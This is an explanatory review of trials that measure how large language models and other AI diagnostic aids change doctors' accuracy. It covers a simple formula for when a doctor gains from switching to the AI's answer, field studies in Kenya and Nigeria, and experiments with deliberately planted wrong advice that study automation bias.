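Doctors can discuss a case with a large language model, which they could not do with Isabel Pro. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is trained on vast amounts of text and replies in ordinary prose, so a doctor can paste in a case, ask for possible diagnoses, and then ask why one is more likely than another. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised trials in which some doctors had such a model and others did not. The gains range from almost nothing to nearly 30 points out of 100, and depend a lot on what doctors do when the model's answer differs from their own.

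### A formula for the gain

Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's diagnosis, and then either keeps the original or switches. If only one of the two is right, switching either corrects an error or creates one. The doctor's accuracy therefore changes by

change in accuracy = *a* × *P*(expert wrong, AI right) − *b* × *P*(expert right, AI wrong)

Of the cases in which only the AI is right, *a* is the share in which the doctor adopts the AI's answer (helpful adoption). Of the cases in which only the doctor is right, *b* is the share in which the doctor adopts the AI's answer (harmful adoption).

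If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, then in 100 cases the AI could correct the doctor in 25.5 (0.30 × 0.85 × 100) and mislead the doctor in 10.5 (0.70 × 0.15 × 100). If the doctor accepts 40% of the corrections (*a* = 0.4) and 10% of the misleading answers (*b* = 0.1), the doctor gains 10.2 correct diagnoses and loses about 1, so accuracy rises by about 9 points, to 79%. If *a* and *b* are both 0.4, the doctor gains the same 10.2 but loses 4.2, so accuracy rises by only 6 points.

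Those 6 points are exactly 0.4 times the 15-point accuracy gap between the AI and the doctor. Whenever *a* equals *b*, the gain is *a* times the accuracy gap, because the formula reduces to *a* × [*P*(expert wrong, AI right) − *P*(expert right, AI wrong)]. Adding the probability that both are right to each term leaves the difference unchanged and turns it into *P*(AI right) − *P*(expert right). A doctor who accepts good and bad advice equally often therefore does no better than one who switches to the AI's answer at random at the same rate. If the AI were less accurate than the doctor, this habit would lower the doctor's accuracy. In the example, the other 3 points come from the doctor's ability to tell good advice from bad.

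At 85%, the AI alone does better than either doctor in the example. With *b* at 0.1, a doctor would have to accept more than 63% of the AI's corrections to beat it, since 0.255*a* − 0.0105 must exceed 0.15. A doctor who always knew whether their own answer or the AI's was right would reach 95.5%, so combining the two well could help a lot.

The formula is too simple in several ways. It leaves out cases in which the doctor and the AI are both wrong but reach the right answer through discussion. For example, a doctor might suspect cellulitis in a painful leg and the AI might suggest a clot, and discussing the evidence against each might lead them to a ruptured cyst behind the knee. In the worked example, both are wrong in only 4.5 of 100 cases, so even a very productive discussion would add little, but it could matter more on harder cases. The formula also assumes that the AI gives one answer,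 when it usually gives several, and it ignores the time the consultation takes and any unnecessary tests that follow. Finally, it assumes that doctors and models make errors independently, but they may well fail on the same cases, which would leave less for discernment to add.

Most trials report only average scores, which aren't enough to work out *a* and *b* separately. Measuring *b* is especially hard when the AI is rarely wrong. That is one reason to plant errors in its advice, as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did.

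### Trials with written cases

The best-known trial is now mostly of historical interest because it used the GPT-4 of late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with GPT-4 and their usual resources, such as Google, or with the usual resources alone. The doctors had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors listed three diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers against a rubric without knowing who had used GPT-4.

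The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%, which they had not expected. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 gained little or nothing from it, even though it scored far higher than they did.

A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), found a clear benefit. It tested management decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy or wait, which often have no single right answer. A doctor who finds a 2 cm nodule in the upper lung might order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans for one who has little time left to live. The 92 doctors worked through up to five cases, receiving the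 information in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and those without it averaged 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the doctors who used it did about as well as the model.

The largest gain was in Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and used a rubric much like the one in the first American trial. Fifty-eight doctors completed it. Those with access to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the doctors with GPT-4o took no longer per case. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

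All the Pakistani doctors had first completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included recognising its mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the trial. The control group had the same training, so the large gain shows how much trained doctors benefit from access to a language model. The trial cannot show how much the training added.

These three trials scored whole answers. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) looked more closely at the list of diagnoses, using 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty American internists took part, with two reading each case. Each first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet search and other references, while the other could also use a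 Google model that the company had trained further on medical material.

The model helped doctors add the right diagnosis to their lists but did much less to help them rank it first. The share of lists containing the right diagnosis was 33.6% without help, 44.5% after a search and 51.8% with the model. Doctors added the right diagnosis to a list that had lacked it in 73 cases after consulting the model, compared with 37 after a search. The lists also grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses without help to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with the model, which accounts for some of the improvement, because this measure counts the right diagnosis anywhere on the list. Doctors put the right diagnosis first about as often with the model (25.2% of cases) as with search (24.3%).

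The lists made with the model were longer, but specialists who had read the full case reports also rated them more appropriate and more comprehensive than the lists made with search. All the researchers worked for Google, and some of the published cases had probably been in the model's training data. In the 56 cases with no sign of this, doctors using the model still did better than those using search on the lenient measure (52.3% against 46.2%), but worse on the strict one (24.6% against 29.2%).

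A smaller study also suggests that most of the benefit comes from seeing the names of possible diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors attempted five cases of rare blood disease three times, with more help from a model each time. Their scores rose when they saw the model's candidate diagnoses, and the further help on the third attempt made no significant difference. Differences between junior doctors and blood specialists also disappeared, but each experience level had only seven doctors, so the study could easily have missed a remaining difference. Some of the improvement in scores may also have come from having a second attempt.

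The formula allows a rough comparison of the four larger trials. If doctors accepted good and bad advice equally often, they would close a fraction *a* of the gap between their usual performance and the AI's. The scores measure different things, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

| Trial | Usual resources | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
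| Management, United States, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
| Right diagnosis on list, Google model | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% | 50% |

The Pakistani doctors had more to gain because they started about 40 points behind the model, compared with 18 points for the American doctors in the first row. But this larger gap explains only a small part of the difference between the two trials. If the Pakistani doctors had closed 11% of their gap, they would have gained about 4 points instead of 29. They evidently took much more of the model's advice. This may be because of the training, because GPT-4o gave better explanations, or because doctors with low scores were more willing to defer.

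The shares are imprecise, especially for the two American trials that used GPT-4. In the first, the interval for the doctors' gain extended to 8 points, about half of the adjusted 16-point gap. In the second, the gap between GPT-4 and the unassisted doctors was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, doctors seem to capture some of the model's advantage usually, but seldom all of it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two systematic reviews from 2026 that also found an average benefit on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied with the model, the cases and the study design, and according to the reviews, studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

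### Trials in clinics

The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor present. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends the officer's notes to an OpenAI model and raises an alert if something looks wrong.

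Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which using AI seems to have helped. While examining an infant, a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home, and she credited AI Consult with helping her. She referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed the defect.

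In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool built on a language model. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The outcomes patients reported did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, ran the study with Penda, so both organisations had an interest in the result.

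*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which by then used GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that even a good tool's effect would have been hard to detect.

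The officers' notes did improve. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate in the AI group. But officers often disregarded the tool's most serious warnings, called "red alerts". Experts reviewed 1,000 of these and judged about 92% safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified 72% of the time.

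*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring *a* and *b* in real clinics. In the study, 21 community health workers saw patients over 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model, and then revised the plan. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, then compared the two plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans were used only for the study and did not affect treatment.

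Health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits after reading the model's comments, but the doctors saw little improvement, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in about as many of the revised ones. The comments slightly reduced the number of missing medications but increased the number of useless tests. For example, the health workers added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which came back positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The model's advice was to make sure that last test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed it by mistake.

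Abaluck and colleagues also classified a recommendation as helpful if it would bring the plan closer to the doctor's, and unhelpful if it would move the plan further away. They used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to do this. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are the shares of helpful and unhelpful recommendations that the health workers followed.

| Subject of the recommendation | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed |
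|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Recorded symptoms and findings | 24% | 23% |

Overall, the health workers followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions at nearly the same rate (*a* was close to *b*). They could tell good suggestions from bad on patient advice, to some extent on prescriptions, and hardly at all on laboratory tests. Unhelpful suggestions about tests outnumbered helpful ones, so following both at nearly the same rate moved the testing plans further from the doctor's. The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard because doctors miss things too, but the extra tests also found very little.

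AI advice can also reach doctors through their patients. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. The chatbot usually warned patients about medicines but recommended tests freely. Although only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. The experiment shows that a model's general tendencies can change what doctors do, but it did not establish whether the new decisions were more often right.

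### Why doctors with AI often score below AI alone

Goh and colleagues (2024) suggested that poor prompting might explain why their doctors did so much worse than GPT-4 alone. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 the full text of each case, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points and the others lost half a point, but both estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference.

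Other trials suggest that prompting explains at most part of the gap between doctors using a model and the model alone. In the Google study, the case was already loaded and the doctors started from a suggested question, yet their lists included the right diagnosis 7 percentage points less often than the model's. They could have copied more of its suggestions, since they were allowed ten diagnoses and listed fewer than eight on average. The Pakistani doctors remained 11.5 points behind GPT-4o after 20 hours of training. In the management trial, doctors with only basic training matched GPT-4.

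A more plausible reason doctors don't use good suggestions is that they are attached to their first diagnosis. The doctors in the Google study had already committed to a list when they saw the model's, and the Kenyan officers had already written notes when an alert appeared. Anchoring would produce low uptake in both cases. It could also explain why doctors caught up with GPT-4 on management decisions, where they may have less of a fixed answer to defend. But unlike a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, these trials didn't vary whether doctors committed to an answer first, so they can't separate anchoring from other reasons for ignoring advice.

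One of those reasons is distrust, and some distrust is sensible. Qazi, who led the Pakistani trial, told LUMS that the doctors did better than GPT-4o in 31% of cases, often because the model had missed a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances. A doctor who could recognise those cases should have been able to beat the model overall. But distrust doesn't explain the Nigerian results well. Nearly 90% of the health workers there said they trusted the model's advice, yet they followed only about a third of its recommendations. They reported an error by the model in 0.5% of visits, perhaps because reporting one meant filling in an explanation. This fits Pham and colleagues' argument that how much people say they trust an AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

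Some of the gap may come from how answers were scored. A model can write a full answer for every part of a rubric within seconds, while a doctor with an hour for six cases has to leave things out. In the first American trial, the final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, the same as a complete list of findings supporting a single diagnosis. In the management trial, longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters, and wrong statements lost no points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. The adjusted figure may understate the benefit, since a better plan sometimes takes more words to describe.

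The Nigerian study found a similar difference between how good the notes looked and how good the care was. Senior doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The senior doctors may have been impressed by better documentation, or their greater training may have helped them see real improvements that the examining doctors missed. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the senior doctors saw more value in the extra care the model recommended.

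The AI alone also did better than assisted doctors when researchers simply counted correct diagnoses, so style can't explain the whole gap between them. The Google model put the right diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases, compared with 25.2% for the doctors using it. This gap is much smaller than in the first American trial, so rubric scores probably overstate how much doctors lose by not deferring to the model.

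### How far the results apply to newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the trials probably understate how often a current model would be right. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, a study by Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026 used 76 real emergency department cases. With only the information available when the patient arrived, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, while the two attending doctors did so in 50.0% to 55.3%. Bokov and colleagues compared eight newer systems on 190 published cases and found that their second opinions varied widely in quality, with GPT-5.6-Sol the best on every measure. Neither result shows what doctors would do with the advice.

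Better models should help doctors, but by less than the models improve. Suppose the AI in the earlier example is right 95% of the time instead of 85%. If the doctor still has an *a* of 0.4 and a *b* of 0.1, the gain rises from about 9 points to 11, so a 10-point improvement in the AI adds only 2 points for the doctor. A doctor who accepts good and bad advice equally often, at a rate of 0.4, would gain 10 points, so discernment now adds 1 point instead of 3. As models improve, the main way for a doctor to gain more is to accept more of their advice, but the results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o provide little evidence about whether doctors will do that. Doctors might trust more accurate models more, or they might keep ignoring most of the suggestions.

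The uptake figures from the clinics may change less than the accuracy figures as models improve. Officers fully followed only a fifth of red alerts even though about 92% of those alerts were sound, so GPT-4o's mistakes were not the main obstacle. Time pressure, habit and the effort of changing a plan would remain with a better model.

A better model would still depend on what the clinician notices and writes down. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the health workers' descriptions of symptoms and findings with the doctors' and asking the model for new comments. Helpful suggestions about laboratory tests rose from 0.37 to about 0.47 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. But overall, the model still made an average of more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

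Models may be weakest at the start of a case, when a doctor most needs ideas. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* reports a study in which every model failed more than 80% of the time at producing a differential diagnosis, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final diagnosis once the information was complete. This seems to conflict with the emergency department study, in which the model's advantage over doctors was greatest when information was scarcest. But the tasks differed, and a model can do badly on an incomplete case and still outperform a doctor. Neither study reports how often the model suggested the right disease when the doctor had missed it.

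## What happens when the suggestion is wrong

Most of the trials described so far gave doctors few chances to follow a bad suggestion, so some researchers have deliberately put errors in the advice.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and his colleagues in Lahore tested how wrong AI suggestions affect physicians' diagnoses, in a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestion for each one. Half of the physicians received the suggestions as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician, which summarises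 new research for doctors, calls the errors clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), set out a scoring rubric like those in the earlier trials. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

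These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the flawed group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound suggestions, the whole loss came from the other three. On those three, the unadjusted gap in first-ranked diagnoses would be about 29 percentage points instead of about 14, and physicians in the flawed group would have ranked the right disease first roughly 62% of the time. Wrong suggestions can't have misled physicians who never opened them, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

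However, the trial doesn't show that flawed AI advice is worse than no advice. Both groups had ChatGPT-4o, so the gap between them combines the help that good suggestions gave one group with any harm that bad suggestions did to the other. If *U* is the average score the physicians would have reached without AI, then

84.9 − 73.3 = (84.9 − *U*) + (*U* − 73.3)

The trial measured only the left side. If *U* were 80, the flawed set of suggestions would have lowered the physicians' scores by 6.7 points. If *U* were 70, the same set would have raised their scores by 3.3 points, because the three sound suggestions would have helped more than the three bad ones hurt. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors without AI averaged only 42.6% on a similar rubric. The two trials are not directly comparable, but a low *U* is quite possible. The talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*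 (Qazi, 2026) describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial did not make that comparison.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raised a different objection in *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* They pointed out that the result resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information on reasoning, so it need not be specific to machines. An inaccurate referral letter or a mistaken colleague can also mislead a doctor. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* cites several studies, none of them about chatbots, in which physicians tended to accept the diagnoses suggested to them.

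The remedy most likely to work depends on why doctors follow ChatGPT's wrong suggestions. If they think computers rarely make mistakes, correcting that belief should help. If they accept any plausible suggestion, whatever its source, warnings about AI won't address much of the problem, and doctors will need to check their colleagues' suggestions just as carefully.

An experiment could settle the question by giving doctors identical wrong suggestions, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a colleague, while a control group receives no suggestion. Comparing the doctors who received suggestions with the control group would show how much harm the wrong advice does. Comparing the two labels would show how much of that harm depends on doctors' beliefs about the source. Ideally, the researchers would also vary the writing style, because a chatbot's long, assured answer might persuade people even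 with a colleague's name on it.

In the closest existing study, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, with a suggested diagnosis for each. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did 38% better. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

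This result supports Zwaan and her colleagues, but each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the label. It also had no group without advice. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not affect how well they did with it. Similarly, what the Nigerian health workers said did not match what they did.

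Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found a hint that AI recommendations influence doctors more than other doctors' prescriptions do. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors chose unaided, a statistically significant change. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted it by 70 ml per hour, which was not significant. But the AI and the other doctors recommended different doses, so the difference may have come from the doses recommended rather than who recommended them.

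Wrong suggestions from people don't always reduce accuracy, either. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, including Zwaan, 2022), 39 medical interns diagnosed six patients from referral letters. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one and two suggested nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interns' average accuracy was 0.46 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a right one and 0.51 with a wrong one, differences that could easily be due to chance. One patient had a painful leg with a skin infection. Of the 15 interns whose letter wrongly suggested a clot, 11 still diagnosed the infection, compared with 4 of the 13 who received no suggestion. These numbers are tiny, but the wrong suggestion did not override most of these interns' own judgment.

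The suggestions did reduce the number of diagnoses interns considered. Interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses with no suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. They wrote these lists after diagnosing all six patients, so the lists may not show exactly what they had considered at the time. Still, an experiment that scores only the final diagnosis could miss this effect.

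### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Two American experiments include a comparison without AI, which the Pakistani trial lacked. Both used an older kind of AI, which gave a score for each of three diseases instead of discussing the case. The earlier one, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 points when they saw a standard model's predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

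The harm from a biased prediction was therefore about four times the benefit of a standard one. If a clinician sees standard predictions in a share *s* of cases and biased ones in the rest, the AI breaks even when

2.9*s* = 11.3(1 − *s*)

which gives *s* ≈ 80%. This is a much stricter requirement than the 19% coverage that a printed list needed in the Berlin experiment. The Berlin students had more to gain, since they were right only 49% of the time without help. The printed list also didn't single out one wrong disease as the answer.

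The later experiment is more realistic because its errors came from a working model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with the same breathing problem. On cases where the model was mostly wrong, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing its predictions. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Even so, the two experiments together are good evidence that wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice.

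### Whether explanations help doctors notice errors

One proposed safeguard is to have the AI explain its predictions so that doctors can spot bad reasoning. In the 2023 experiment, half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in old people pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. Yet biased predictions still reduced accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps, compared with 11.3 points without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

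A heatmap shows which part of an image a model relied on, but the doctor has to work out why that part mattered. A language model can explain its diagnosis in words, which ought to be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and GPT-4 in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors.

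Their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning made errors easier to reject only compared with ranked lists, which radiologists followed much more often when the top diagnosis was wrong. Part of its advantage over plain answers may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't.

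Explanations made little difference in intensive care either. Nagendran and colleagues showed some doctors which patient data had most influenced the recommended dose. The fluid dose shifted by 85 ml per hour with this explanation and 90 ml without it. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the advice.

### Warning doctors about doubtful suggestions

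After the planted-error trial, Qazi's group tested whether a warning could help doctors reject bad advice. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the design. Every participant diagnosed six vignettes with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. Half of the participants also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each suggestion. To choose the colour, the researchers had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the suggestion, then averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

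In June 2026 results from 72 physicians, those who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the colours, because participants saw either both or neither.

The colours can also do harm if the ratings are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors follow 40 of every 100 wrong suggestions when there are no colours. With colours, they follow only 10% of the wrong suggestions marked red, but 60% of the others, because the lack of red reassures them. If the ratings mark 80 of the 100 red, doctors follow 20 wrong suggestions (8 red and 12 others), half as many as without colours. If the ratings mark only 20 red, doctors follow 50 (2 red and 48 others), more than without colours. In this example, the ratings must mark more than 40% of the wrong suggestions red to reduce the number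 that doctors follow. Marking sound suggestions red could also lead doctors to reject advice that would have corrected a mistake.

The errors that the researchers planted in the suggestions were probably easier to catch than a model's own mistakes would be. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would rate its own diagnoses, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly. The other two models might make the same mistake. Overconfident ratings would also make red signals rare. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three models' confidence ratings were 95% for almost everything, doctors would hardly ever see red.

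A more drastic option is to hide the doubtful predictions. Jabbour and colleagues (2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions, using the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, and instead showed a message that the model was leaving the decision to the clinician. The table compares clinicians' treatment choices with no AI, with the doubtful predictions visible, and with them hidden.

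| Help given | Right decision | Treated when treatment was unnecessary | Failed to treat when treatment was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Doubtful predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Doubtful predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't. They could still see predictions for the other diseases, which may have drawn their attention away from the hidden one. Either way, telling a doctor that the AI has made no prediction is different from having no AI. For these patients, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

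### Whether experience protects

In several studies, experienced doctors resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but it can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

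In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the less specialised doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Some might have been wrong without the advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2025) did measure performance without AI, and found that wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, who train for longer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

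Experienced doctors might do better because they recognise bad advice, or because they pay less attention to all advice. The second explanation would be less encouraging, since those doctors would also miss useful corrections. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* provides some evidence from the diagnosis of ear infections. It uses an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience. A similar index, for keeping a wrong diagnosis despite good advice, also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68. The experienced doctors were better at both using good advice and rejecting bad advice, which suggests that they could tell the two apart and weren't just ignoring the AI.

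*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. In four of them, experts followed the advice less often than novices did, while the other seven found no clear relationship. The studies defined expertise in different ways, and how often people follow advice is hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice was right.

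It is less clear whether learning about AI protects doctors. The 20-hour course did not make the physicians in the Pakistani trial immune to wrong suggestions, but because all of them had taken it, the trial doesn't show how many errors it helped them catch. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds without knowing whether their rankings had improved.

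Practical experience with AI may help a little. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 12 points among those who hadn't. With hidden predictions, the experienced users performed about as well as they had without AI. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

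### Errors that nobody planted

Experiments that plant errors need many of them. In the Pakistani trial, half of the suggestions given to the flawed-advice group were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram experiment. A good model is wrong much less often, so the average harm per patient would be smaller. Rare errors might be harder to catch, since a long run of good advice could make doctors complacent, but *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* tested for this effect and did not find it.

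Two pathology studies estimate how often wrong AI advice overturns a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that inaccurate AI advice overturned correct assessments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the consequences worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a model for diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples, in which only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%) changed from a right diagnosis to the model's wrong one.

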